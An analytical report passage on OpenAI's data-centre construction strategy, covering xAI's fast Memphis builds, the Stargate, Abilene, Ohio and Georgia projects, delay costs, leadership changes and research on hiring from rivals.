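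Other developers are already copying the on-site turbines. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, expect data centres to have more than 40 gigawatts of their own generation by 2028. This is good evidence that the method works outside Memphis, but its fastest version depended on a state regulator that accepted trailer-mounted turbines without permits. Brown's ruling concerns Mississippi's rules and other courts may disagree, but it makes a lawsuit a foreseeable risk for any company that now tries the same thing.

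The empty factory mattered a great deal in 2024, but it is harder to copy at the size OpenAI wants. Colossus 2 fits about 450 megawatts into a million-square-foot warehouse. A 10-gigawatt campus would need more than twenty such warehouses, so most of the buildings would have to be new. This may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, because xAI now puts up new buildings quickly too.

Musk's own contribution is the hardest to transfer, and a new employer would get none of it by hiring one of his managers. He was willing to run turbines first and argue about permits afterwards, which a more cautious board might not allow. He also has help from his other companies. Tesla makes the batteries, and SpaceX has begun making turbine blades itself, which cuts generator delays by 18 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX starts in-house turbine blade manufacturing to boost gas-powered generator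 output*.

### Building since Mayo left

xAI does not seem to have slowed down since Mayo's departure, which probably came between May and July 2026. Musk confirmed a fourth Memphis data centre that August, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026). By early November Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction across several sites. They put the construction time of one new Memphis building, nicknamed MiniHard, at about five months, and expected another in Mississippi to take about four.

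These are analysts' estimates, and the four-month figure is a forecast. MiniHard was also under construction by 23 June, so Mayo may have helped plan it. There is more reason to doubt the company's targets than its record. To go from 1.4 gigawatts in October 2026 to 10 by the end of 2027, it would have to add about 600 megawatts a month, roughly ten times the average rate between March and October. Knuhtsen and colleagues nevertheless think even SpaceX's newer target of about 13 gigawatts is possible, and say they have already identified more than 9 gigawatts.

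If xAI can keep this up without Mayo, its speed cannot have depended much on him alone. That weakens the idea that OpenAI took something vital from xAI. It also slightly strengthens the case that others can learn the method, since the people who stayed have evidently carried on with it. SpaceX is now trying the method at Starbase, its rocket site in Texas, hundreds of miles from the Memphis factory and the Southaven turbines. Musk will still be in charge there, so even a quick build would not show that the method works without him.

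## How OpenAI obtains computing capacity

xAI, where Mayo worked, took over buildings and fitted them out itself. OpenAI has mostly left that work to others, so it has had little use for someone who builds quickly. But in July 2026, the month of the Journal's report about Mayo, OpenAI announced a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia that it will develop itself. In August it signed a lease on an even larger one in Ohio.

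### Three routes to capacity

OpenAI can develop its own site, lease a whole facility that another company finances and owns, or rent capacity on servers that a cloud company owns and runs. This choice largely determines who loses money when a building is late and how much OpenAI's build-and-delivery manager can do about the delay.

| Route | Who finances the building | Who carries the risk of delay | What OpenAI's manager can affect |
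|---|---|---|---|
| Own site | OpenAI and any partners it finds | Mainly OpenAI | Design, contractors, permits, power, order of work |
| Leased facility | The owner and its lenders, relying on OpenAI's future rent | The owner, which gets no rent; OpenAI, which gets no compute | Specification, inspection, testing, handover |
| Rented cloud capacity | The cloud company or its landlord | The cloud company; OpenAI, which gets no compute | Little beyond the requirements in the contract |

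These routes overlap. A cloud company may commission an entire campus for one customer, which then has more influence over it than a customer renting a few servers would. The Information reports that OpenAI has a group that works on the technical design of the data centres it uses, so the company evidently has some say even in buildings that others own.

### Stargate's changes of course

Stargate began as a construction plan in which OpenAI's partners did most of the work. According to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*, Oracle would provide hardware and software, SoftBank would secure the finance, and OpenAI would receive the computing power. In September 2025 OpenAI announced five more sites. Oracle would finance three of them and oversee their construction as part of a $300 billion cloud contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and OpenAI would build the other two with SoftBank.

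By April 2026 Stargate had seven US sites, with more than 9 gigawatts planned. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists a developer other than OpenAI for each site. Crusoe built the one in Abilene, Texas. Vantage had sites in Texas and Wisconsin, STACK Infrastructure had one in New Mexico, and Related Digital had one in Michigan. SoftBank was developing the other two through a subsidiary or a joint venture.

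OpenAI's supposed retreat from building in March 2026 looks smaller given that it was already renting at Abilene and other companies were building the rest of Stargate. The Information reported that month that OpenAI had decided to rent more servers from the big cloud companies instead of building its own data centres. OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2, and Microsoft took over the expansion. OpenAI told reporters that it "chose to put that additional capacity in other locations", according to *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset* (Oladimeji, 2026).

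The Georgia campus, announced in July, was a bigger change. It was the first data centre for which OpenAI was the lead developer and designer, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026). The Ohio lease and the Journal's report of a revived effort to lease whole facilities followed in August. OpenAI also kept renting capacity. In November, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply it with 457 megawatts for six years.

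OpenAI seems to be adding ways to obtain computing capacity because no single partner can supply as much as it wants. It has also been careful with money ahead of a stock-market listing. It recently paused projects in Britain and Norway, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre*.

### Abilene

OpenAI rents its computing capacity at Abilene, although it is the only user. According to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an entry in a data centre directory, Crusoe built eight data centre buildings on Lancium's campus and leases them to Oracle, which owns the chips and runs the computers for OpenAI. Crusoe raised about $15 billion in debt and equity, and construction cost about $12 billion, according to the anonymous *gigawatt site inventory*. This is a weak source, but it is consistent with industry costs.

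Builders began clearing land in Abilene at the end of May 2024. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which relies on satellite images, filings and company statements, estimates that the first building was fully working by late September 2025. By that estimate, the building took Crusoe sixteen months, far longer than xAI's first build, but xAI started with a factory instead of bare land. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were working by 1 November.

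The campus now has about 824 megawatts of computing load, the power used by the computers themselves. Including cooling and other uses, it can draw about 1.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion, which must include the chips.

The third and fourth buildings looked complete in a satellite image from 24 March 2026. But on 22 April Oracle reported only 200 megawatts in operation, the capacity of the first two buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the next two started full operation around 23 May. Installing and testing equipment probably took most of those two months. A build-and-delivery manager could therefore save time even after the roof and cooling are in place.

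### The Ohio project

OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing load for 20 years at a campus in Pike County, Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). That is almost ten times Abilene's computing load. SB Energy, SoftBank's energy and data centre developer, will build, own and operate the campus on and around a former uranium-enrichment site. The 10 gigawatts in some reports is the generating capacity that SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build for the campus, according to NVIDIA (2026).

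OpenAI will start paying only as SB Energy completes capacity, so SB Energy and its lenders bear most of the financial risk of construction delays. OpenAI bears some of that risk as an investor in SB Energy. During a delay, it would also have to find compute elsewhere or do without.

NVIDIA, which will supply all the chips, has guaranteed up to $105 billion. It had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). NVIDIA's shares fell about 4.5 per cent during trading in July after news of the larger figure, because investors worried that the company was financing demand for its own products. NVIDIA says the deal is not circular financing because OpenAI will pay the rent.

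The guarantee applies if OpenAI stops paying or becomes insolvent. The owner would then look for another tenant or a buyer. If the owner recovers less than a guaranteed minimum value, NVIDIA would pay the difference (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*). OpenAI has agreed to repay NVIDIA, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, but it might be unable to if it is insolvent.

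The guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, and NVIDIA has an option on the rest. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says the guarantee takes effect in phases as data centres enter service between 2028 and 2030. So it helps SB Energy borrow by protecting lenders if the tenant can't pay, but not if SB Energy finishes the data centres late.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang says that a gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and the building's shell. This rule of thumb helps estimate the cost of all three projects. At those rates, the part of the Ohio site that NVIDIA is backing would cost $64 billion to $72 billion before any chips. The guarantee can exceed this because it covers some of the rent and power payments over 20 years.

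Most of the work is still ahead. SB Energy has not decided how to split the project's financing between equity and debt. The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028, largely on existing power lines, but the rest needs new power plants and about 50 miles of very high-voltage line. Construction of the first gas plant, about 2 gigawatts, should begin in early 2027 if the state's siting board approves it. Key parts of the federal environmental review should finish in late December 2026. In July, Ohio's environmental regulator found a water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information, according to local reports cited by Data Center Frontier.

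The timetable is demanding even with the approvals. SB Energy would have to add about 150 megawatts a month for four years to go from 800 megawatts in 2028 to 8 gigawatts in 2032. Abilene grew by about 55 megawatts a month in the thirteen months after its first building opened.

### The Georgia project

OpenAI plans to put up four buildings on 1,400 acres in Effingham County, near Savannah, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). It calls the site Project Camellia and has arranged to buy 3.2 gigawatts of power from the utility, Georgia Power. Several hundred megawatts should come online from 2028 and the rest by 2032. OpenAI has promised to cut the site's power use when demand on the grid is high, much as xAI did in Memphis.

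OpenAI has committed $20 billion in the county to qualify for tax incentives. Sachin Katti, then its vice-president of compute strategy, told Bloomberg that the full site would cost more than $30 billion. That figure can't include the chips, because 3.2 gigawatts with chips would cost at least $160 billion by Huang's rule of thumb. The 3.2 gigawatts is the supply from the utility, which would support about 2.2 gigawatts of computers at Abilene's ratio. Land, power and shells for that would cost $33 billion to $37 billion, close to Katti's figure.

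Constantin describes Georgia as the first site that OpenAI "designed and led itself", though the design is not finished. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) says that significant work remains on "design, financing, and operating model". The company is looking for partners to help fund and build the campus, so it may not bear the whole cost or all the risk of delay. Katti said that OpenAI had learned design lessons that would "cut costs as well as make it faster to build", and the company plans to publish its blueprints.

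By October OpenAI had applied for a federal permit to fill 72 acres of wetlands at the site. On 6 November three residents filed a racketeering lawsuit against OpenAI and county officials over the project, according to Baxtel.

Mayo's experience should help most in Georgia, because OpenAI can choose the contractors and decide the order of work there. He also dealt with permits and local opposition in Memphis. OpenAI appears to expect more sites of this kind. In early November it published commitments for future campuses that it owns and said it would stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials when discussing new sites.

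### How much OpenAI plans to spend

The published totals for OpenAI's spending range from $500 billion to $1.4 trillion, mainly because they count different things. The two most often compared both cover OpenAI's own spending on compute through 2030, but one is more recent. In February 2026 a source told Reuters that OpenAI expected to spend about $600 billion, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026). By July the projection had risen to about $750 billion. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* (2026), which summarizes the Journal's report, attributes the increase to new agreements with cloud companies.

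NVIDIA also uses the figure of $600 billion through 2030, but for the value of its own equipment in about 16 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI. Some of that capacity depends on NVIDIA extending the Ohio arrangement. The figure works out at $37.5 billion a gigawatt, which matches Huang's estimate for the computing equipment alone. The $600 billion excludes buildings, electricity and other companies' chips, and it may include equipment that cloud companies buy to serve OpenAI.

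Stargate's partners together planned to invest $500 billion. *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025) gives the largest figure, reporting that OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of capacity. At about $47 billion a gigawatt, this is probably the full cost of building and equipping the sites, including costs that partners would pay first and recover from OpenAI over many years. OpenAI itself could therefore spend much less than $1.4 trillion before 2030.

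Much of the $750 billion will go to cloud companies. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion, and its contract with Amazon Web Services is worth $138 billion over eight years, according to ConstructConnect, which cites the Journal. Some of the Amazon payments will fall after 2030, but the two contracts are still far larger than the $30 billion that OpenAI and its partners may spend on construction in Georgia. OpenAI is spending most of its money on capacity that its own builders have the least influence over.

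### What a month of delay costs

Idle chips are expensive because they lose value as better ones come out. Abilene gives a realistic example. By Huang's figures, chips, networking and storage make up roughly 70 per cent of the cost of a large AI site, or about $21.8 billion of Abilene's $31.2 billion. Suppose that this equipment has a useful life of five years, or 60 months, which is only an assumption. Each month that all of it stands idle then wastes:

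$21.8 billion ÷ 60 = about $363 million

That is about $45 million a month for each of the eight buildings. With a six-year life, the loss for the whole site falls to about $303 million a month. Using the anonymous inventory's $12 billion for construction, instead of Huang's percentages, gives $320 million.

This loss occurs only if the chips arrive before the site is ready. If the chips arrive on time and the whole site is three months late, the waste is about $1.1 billion. If the chips are also three months late, they never stand idle, so finishing the building earlier would save nothing on chips. The building would stand empty instead, which costs much less, about $39 million a month if the other $9.4 billion of Abilene's cost is spread over 20 years.

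An idle site also earns no revenue. Cleanview estimates that AI data centres bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, which for Abilene would be roughly $690 million to $820 million a month. That revenue has to pay for the chips, so adding the lost revenue to the cost of the idle chips would be double counting. Here too, a late building causes the loss only if the chips are ready to run.

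Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, so it bears the loss of value when they sit idle, while OpenAI loses the use of them. OpenAI would bear both losses at a site where it buys the chips. The losses could be much larger in Ohio, where NVIDIA expects to receive $150 billion to $200 billion for each generation of equipment for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Assuming the same five-year life, leaving all of that equipment idle for a month would waste $2.5 billion to $3.3 billion. SB Energy is building in phases, so only part of the equipment is likely to be idle at any one time.

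A reliable completion date can therefore be nearly as valuable as an early one, because OpenAI and its suppliers can time chip deliveries to match it. Build-and-delivery managers can help with this even when they can't speed up construction.

### Whether OpenAI needs faster building

OpenAI clearly wants more compute soon. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said after the US midterm elections in November that the company had to "keep investing to meet customer demand", according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). NVIDIA writes that a shortage of compute increasingly limits the growth of companies like OpenAI, though NVIDIA has an interest in that view. But much of the capacity OpenAI has arranged is still years away. In April, Epoch AI projected that five of the seven Stargate sites would be completed in the last quarter of 2028.

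But faster construction would not always bring that capacity online sooner. In Shackelford County, Texas, Vantage is building a campus for OpenAI that will run on gas engines. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas...* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the first permit for the engines covered 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs. Texas approved 2,582 megawatts only in November 2026, after a two-month pause in such permits, when construction was already well under way. Politics may slow other projects. *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that OpenAI discussed revising its capacity expectations for 2027 after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won elections.

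Leasing may also reduce OpenAI's need for builders. The Next Web argued this in August, calling Stargate "a construction programme" and whole-facility leasing a matter of procurement. The argument has some merit, because SB Energy will hire the contractors in Ohio and OpenAI's manager can't direct their daily work.

Other companies were also building the Stargate sites, so OpenAI is not giving up a construction business. SB Energy has yet to build most of the Ohio capacity, and OpenAI and NVIDIA are taking part in its design, testing and commissioning (the final checks that power, cooling and computers work together). Somebody at OpenAI has to specify what the buildings must do, catch mistakes while they are still cheap to fix, and refuse a building that isn't ready. An experienced manager would also know to avoid repeatedly changing the specification, which can delay the owner.

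A limited form of the third premise is therefore true. OpenAI needs capacity sooner, and the Ohio timetable requires much faster delivery than Abilene achieved. A manager like Mayo can speed up delivery most in Georgia, where OpenAI is the developer. In Ohio he could probably save weeks in design reviews and testing, but he can't build the power plants that the later phases need. His speed as a builder hardly matters for the capacity that OpenAI rents from existing cloud data centres.

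## Who runs OpenAI's data centres

OpenAI's infrastructure group has had three heads in 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, oversaw it until about March, Sachin Katti ran it until October, and Uday Ruddarraju, who once ran infrastructure at xAI, runs it now. Mayo joined during these changes. He seems to have real control over how OpenAI builds on its own sites, but other people decide where those sites are, who pays for them and when the power arrives.

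### From Brockman to Ruddarraju

In 2025 Brockman arranged many of OpenAI's infrastructure deals himself, and Fortune (2025) called him the company's "builder-in-chief". That November OpenAI hired Katti, Intel's chief technology and AI officer. Brockman wrote that Katti would work "on designing and building our compute infrastructure", according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel AI Chief Leaves for OpenAI After Less Than a Year* (2025). Katti had spent much of his career in academia, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026).

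Anissa Gardizy reported on 16 March 2026, in The Information's *Org Charts* series, that OpenAI had divided its computing work into three groups. One handled the technical design of data centres, one the partnerships with cloud and chip companies, and one the day-to-day management of sites already in use. Katti oversaw all three. The groups' leaders had previously reported to Brockman, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*. None of the groups had construction as its stated purpose, which fit OpenAI's recent decision to rent more servers and build less.

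Several people behind the original Stargate plan left around this time. Keith Heyde, the director of physical infrastructure, had argued that OpenAI should have its own data centres. He left shortly before the split. In April The Information reported that three more had left or were about to leave: Peter Hoeschele, who had helped start Stargate; Shamez Hemani, who worked on business development and compute planning; and Anuj Saharan, another senior member of the compute group. All three were joining Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026). Constantin, citing the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, later named Heyde instead of Saharan as one of the three. Bloomberg's list is probably right, since it matches The Information's, though Heyde may have gone to Meta separately.

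OpenAI promoted Ruddarraju as they left. He became its chief technology officer for compute in July after a year as head of compute and infrastructure, according to Morris in *OpenAI Promotes Compute Infrastructure Leader to CTO Role*. Kulkarni (2026) reported on 19 July, in *Uday Ruddarraju Appointed CTO, Compute At Microsoft-Backed OpenAI*, that Ruddarraju had announced the promotion on LinkedIn.

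Chris Malone's exit as head of data centres became public on 24 August, after 17 months in the job. Before he left, he had stopped reporting to Brockman and begun reporting to Katti, according to TechRadar. Brockman told reporters in July that he had been "very focused" on compute the year before but was now working on the "compute-powered economy", according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

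Katti also left, writing on 14 October that his last day would be 15 November and that he would then become an adviser, according to Kumar (2026), in *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI “to build something new”*. He had led the group for about seven months. Ruddarraju took over both compute and infrastructure, including the commercial partnerships. Richard Ho, OpenAI's chip chief, took over GPT-Infra, a new business that Katti had also been running. The group's top leadership seems not to have changed again by early December, though a reshuffle at Mayo's level might not make the news.

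### How OpenAI divided Malone's job

Malone had led the "design, construction and operation" of OpenAI's data centres, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026). By late August three people had taken over his work, with Ruddarraju leading the data centre team, Mayo running build and delivery, and Spas Lazarov leading data centre engineering. Lazarov had been Apple's director of data centre engineering before he joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Hires Engineers From xAI, Tesla, Meta and Apple*. Mayo joined about a year later.

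The table combines the reported jobs with the descriptions of the work in OpenAI's job advertisements. The boundaries are approximate, especially between design and construction.

| Area | Who leads it | What it mainly decides |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering design | Lazarov | Layout, power and cooling systems, equipment specifications |
| Build and delivery | Mayo | Order of work, contractors' schedules, response to delays, readiness for handover |
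| Commercial partnerships | Katti until October, now Ruddarraju | Which companies supply capacity, who owns a site, price and contract dates |

Lazarov's decisions limit Mayo's. If the design calls for a transformer that takes two years to arrive, a construction manager can order it early or ask for a different one, but he can't leave it out. Some of xAI's speed came from choosing equipment it could get quickly, so Mayo would need Lazarov's agreement to do the same.

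OpenAI advertised for someone to run data centre delivery on 30 March, within two weeks of the report on the March split. *Head of Data Center Delivery* (2026) offered $347,000 to $495,000 a year for getting compute ready on time and to the required quality, managing suppliers, leading a team and reporting progress to executives. The timing would fit Mayo's move, since he apparently still worked for xAI in early May and was at OpenAI by July, but nobody has reported that he filled this post. If he did, he has some say in projects before construction starts, because the job involved working with colleagues on everything from deal-making to operations.

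His influence also depends on whose site it is. At a campus that OpenAI builds itself, its construction staff work with outside contractors to turn designs into working facilities, according to OpenAI's *Construction Manager, Industrial Compute*. Its project engineers also deal with utilities and permitting agencies, and its specialists lead the final tests, according to OpenAI's *Commissioning Project Lead, Data Center Delivery*. At partners' sites in New Mexico, Texas and Michigan, OpenAI wants its staff to make sure the partners meet the dates in their contracts. If a partner misses a date, OpenAI can complain and perhaps claim money, but its manager can't send in another crew.

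Mayo's reporting line is not public. He may have reported at first to Ruddarraju, who led the data centre team in August, or to Katti, as Malone had. Ruddarraju has headed the whole group since October, so Mayo must now work under him, either directly or through another manager.

Mayo probably benefits from having a former xAI colleague, Ruddarraju, in charge. Ruddarraju knows how quickly xAI worked, so he is unlikely to need persuading that such speed is possible. He is also more of a computing specialist than a builder. Before xAI he spent nearly six years at Robinhood, a share-trading company, where he started as a software engineer. He told Bloomberg in October that he must now spend more time on the commercial side, which may give Mayo and Lazarov more freedom over the buildings.

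Ruddarraju had been at OpenAI for a year before Mayo arrived and could have introduced some of xAI's methods himself. If the Georgia campus is built quickly, it will be hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to Mayo.

### Why so many people left

OpenAI describes the changes as a reorganisation "to support the scale and pace of our work". That fits some of the details, since Malone's duties had passed to other people before he left, and Katti gave a month's notice while the business leaders under him stayed. But OpenAI seems unlikely to have planned the whole sequence, because it would hardly have put Katti in charge in March intending to replace him in October.

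A change of strategy explains the spring departures better. Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan had helped launch the original Stargate, and they left within weeks of the report that OpenAI would rent more servers instead of building its own data centres. The Next Web applied the same explanation to Malone, pointing to the revival of leasing, but it fits him less well. OpenAI had announced its first self-developed campus a month earlier and had reportedly just hired Mayo, so a head of data centres had more construction ahead in August than in March.

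Another possible reason is OpenAI's planned stock-market listing. The company filed confidentially in June, and Sarah Friar, its finance chief, told staff in August that it would go public in 2027 or sooner. Ten days before Malone's exit became public, a source told Axios that the wider run of departures was an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. The article was mainly about sales, operations and safety executives, though, and investors will care much more about what OpenAI spends on compute than about a head of data centres who reported to a vice-president. The listing may have contributed to the departures indirectly, by influencing the decision to rent.

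Or OpenAI may simply be unstable. TechRadar reports that Business Insider had counted thirteen senior departures in 2026 by 21 August, before Malone's. Brockman replies that OpenAI's fame means "every departure gets scrutinized". That is a fair point about the count, which means little without figures from other companies growing as fast, but fame doesn't explain why three Stargate leaders went to the same competitor at once. The Next Web also suggests a more ordinary reason, that people who get through such an intense period tend to leave once their shares vest (become theirs to keep).

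The most likely explanation is that the strategy drove people out in the spring and OpenAI then reorganised around the gaps. Malone's reason for leaving remains unknown, but his next job might help explain it. If he joins a company that builds its own data centres, that would suggest he wanted to build more than OpenAI would let him.

OpenAI's explanation will look much stronger if Ruddarraju, Lazarov and Mayo are still in their jobs at the end of 2027. If data-centre executives keep leaving while OpenAI announces more campuses of its own, a retreat from building can't be the reason for the departures. The listing prospectus should also help, because OpenAI will have to disclose its compute commitments and may have to name the people it depends on most.

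The Next Web proposes watching whether sites miss their public dates. The test is sensible but slow, since neither the Georgia nor the Ohio site is expected to deliver any capacity before 2028. A late permit or power line could also cause a delay unrelated to staffing.

### What Mayo can change

Others had settled much of Mayo's work before he could influence it. In his farewell post, Katti wrote that OpenAI had secured "double-digit gigawatts of new compute capacity" over the past year, in Ohio, Georgia and elsewhere. Mayo can't easily reopen those agreements, but he can affect how fast OpenAI turns them into working data centres.

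OpenAI had reportedly hoped to build the first data centre of its own in Milam County, Texas, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own the site. OpenAI's team made several trips to Japan in September and October 2025 to negotiate with SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, according to Tom's Hardware. The companies compromised in January 2026, and each invested $500 million in SB Energy, which would build and operate the campus using OpenAI's design. OpenAI's construction staff could then check SB Energy's work but no longer had their own site to run.

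Financing is another constraint. The Deep Dive attributes OpenAI's March retreat from building to lenders' refusal to finance huge construction costs for an unprofitable company. Katti put it more gently, saying that lenders were "very conservative" and wanted to avoid a boom and bust. OpenAI is still seeking partners to help fund the Georgia campus. If potential partners hesitate, Mayo can still prepare the site and line up contractors but may not be able to commit to the largest orders.

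Other people and companies also handle most of the electricity supply. Georgia Power will supply the Georgia campus from 2028, and in August OpenAI advertised for someone to lead its power trading, a separate job from construction. At xAI, Mayo could write to a regulator about temporary turbines and have the first ones on site a week later. To try that in Georgia, he would probably need agreement from his superiors, the power staff and the company's lawyers, who would now have to consider the October ruling against xAI.

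The first building at Abilene took about sixteen months. If Mayo cut a tenth from a similar construction schedule, he would save about seven weeks, which is modest but useful. OpenAI would gain those weeks only if the power and chips were ready too.

Mayo might save more time by preventing changes. Katti said of construction, "It's a three-year cycle. But our needs are changing every three months." A new generation of chips may need more cooling or a different power supply, and redesigning a half-finished building is slow and expensive. A manager who can refuse a late change, or insist that it wait for the next building, can protect the schedule. The best single measure of Mayo's authority would be whether he can overrule Lazarov's engineers on such changes or must take the dispute to Ruddarraju, but no public information shows which is true.

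Mayo probably has enough authority to change how OpenAI builds in Georgia, but much less over what it builds or where. At OpenAI, several executives and outside companies share the decisions that Musk could make alone at xAI. Even with Ruddarraju's full support, Mayo would have to wait for some of those decisions.

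## What a company gains by hiring from a rival

At OpenAI, Mayo has a new boss, mostly new colleagues and an undeveloped site in Georgia. Research on people who change employers suggests that many do worse afterwards, because part of their success came from the company they left. But most of that research concerns financial analysts, chief executives and engineers, and a construction manager's skills may transfer more easily than theirs.

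### What Mayo could take with him

Mayo's general skills should transfer easily to OpenAI. A good construction manager can spot the one late item in a schedule that will hold up everything else, and can tell when a contractor's promise is unrealistic. Mayo has already changed industries once, going from oil rigs to supercomputers, The Information reported. Moving between two companies that both need data centres should be easier.

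Mayo also learned things that are useful only at xAI, and so help OpenAI very little, such as how to get a quick decision from Musk or how to work with Tesla on batteries when Musk runs both companies.

Mayo's contacts in the Memphis mayor's office and at Mississippi's air regulator can't help him in Georgia, but those at large electrical contractors and turbine suppliers might, because these companies work all over the country. A supplier who trusts Mayo may answer his call first when equipment is scarce. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* gives hair stylists and restaurant chefs as examples of workers who can take both their expertise and their customers to a new employer. A builder can bring his contractors in a similar way, though OpenAI may already have chosen many of its own.

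A team's working habits are the hardest thing to transfer to another company. People who have worked together know who decides what, whose estimates are too optimistic and which problems they can solve without a meeting. Mayo can describe those habits to new colleagues, but they will need time to form their own.

### Analysts who changed banks

In the best-known study of this question, *Can They Take it With Them?*, Groysberg and Nanda followed research analysts at Wall Street investment banks from 1988 to 1996. These analysts advise investors on the shares of particular companies, and the "stars" were those whom investors had voted among the best in an annual magazine poll. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, a 2004 article from the same project, reports a sample of 1,052 stars at 78 banks and an average fall in performance of about 20 per cent after a move.

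*Can They Take It With Them?*, the published version of the study by Groysberg, Nanda and Linda-Eling Lee, found that stars who changed banks did worse immediately and for at least five years. The decline was largest among those who went to a weaker bank and those who moved without teammates. Stars who moved between similar banks did worse for only two years. Those who joined a stronger bank or brought colleagues with them showed no significant decline.

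The stars who joined stronger banks did not do worse after moving, which suggests that the other stars' decline was not just chance. Analysts who top a poll have often just had an unusually good year and would probably have done worse afterward even if they had stayed, but that should have been true of both groups. Stronger banks may, however, have been better at choosing whom to hire.

OpenAI is a weaker builder than xAI. Georgia is the first site it has led itself, while xAI had three large buildings running before Mayo left. He also moved without his construction team, as far as anyone has reported. Analysts who moved to a weaker firm without their team were in the groups that did worst.

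The comparison with analysts has limits. An analyst's standing depends on investors' votes, and a new bank may have a smaller sales force to show them the analyst's reports, so some of the measured decline may be lost visibility. This problem doesn't apply to a builder, whose results are measured in dates and costs. But a builder relies on far more people than an analyst does, so losing a good team could hurt a builder more.

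OpenAI can also gain even if Mayo does worse than he did in Memphis. If he loses a fifth of his effectiveness, as the average star does, he could still be much better than the person OpenAI would otherwise have put in the job.

### General Electric's executives

In *Are Leaders Portable?*, a 2006 Harvard Business Review article, Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria studied 20 executives whom other companies hired between 1989 and 2001 from General Electric, then famous for training managers. In 17 cases the hiring company's share price jumped at once, before the executive had done anything in the new job, and the average gain in market value across all 20 was $1.1 billion, according to Workforce.

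The best of the companies later earned shareholders over 60 per cent a year more than comparable companies did, while the worst earned 30 per cent a year less, according to *Proof That the Right Leader Matters* (2012), a blog post by an executive search consultant. Groysberg and his colleagues attributed much of the difference to how well an executive's skills matched the company's needs. An executive who had learned to cut costs, for example, did better at a company that needed to cut them.

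The study covers only twenty people, and these General Electric executives had much more power than Mayo has. A chief executive can replace managers who resist a new method, whereas Mayo works under Ruddarraju and shares decisions with the design engineers. The study is more useful as a warning against getting excited about a hire, because investors knew where the executives came from and still couldn't tell which of them would succeed.

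Groysberg (2011), in *Transferable skills?*, concluded from this work that companies should develop their own people instead of chasing stars. This advice suits a bank with hundreds of analysts to train, but it helps OpenAI less because the company had few experienced builders of its own to promote.

### Engineers who moved with their ideas

Studies of engineers are more encouraging for OpenAI. They test whether the new employer learns from the hire, which is closer to the fifth premise than whether the person still performs well. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) examined the patents of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so researchers can see when a firm starts using ideas from an engineer's former employer.

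Using regressions, Song and colleagues found that such transfers were more likely when the new firm was less tied to its existing technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's main field. OpenAI fits all three quite well. It has little history of building, it knows much more about AI models than about substations, and construction is not its main business.

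However, patents are an imperfect guide to construction, because much of what a site manager knows is not written down. An engineer may also keep developing his old ideas at a new firm without his colleagues learning them, in which case the firm loses that knowledge if he leaves.

Esade's *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge* describes more recent research by Pham and co-authors on why colleagues fail to adopt a newcomer's methods. When the parts of a company's existing approach reinforce one another, employees may be reluctant to change any of them. How well that approach already works also matters. OpenAI's construction group is too new to have many settled habits, which should help Mayo. SB Energy has its own methods for the Ohio campus, which he may find harder to change.

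Knowledge can also flow back to the company that lost the employee. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, a study of semiconductor firms, found that firms became more likely to cite another firm's patents after losing employees to it, presumably because friends keep talking after one of them changes jobs. If Mayo still speaks to people in Memphis, xAI could learn something about how OpenAI builds.

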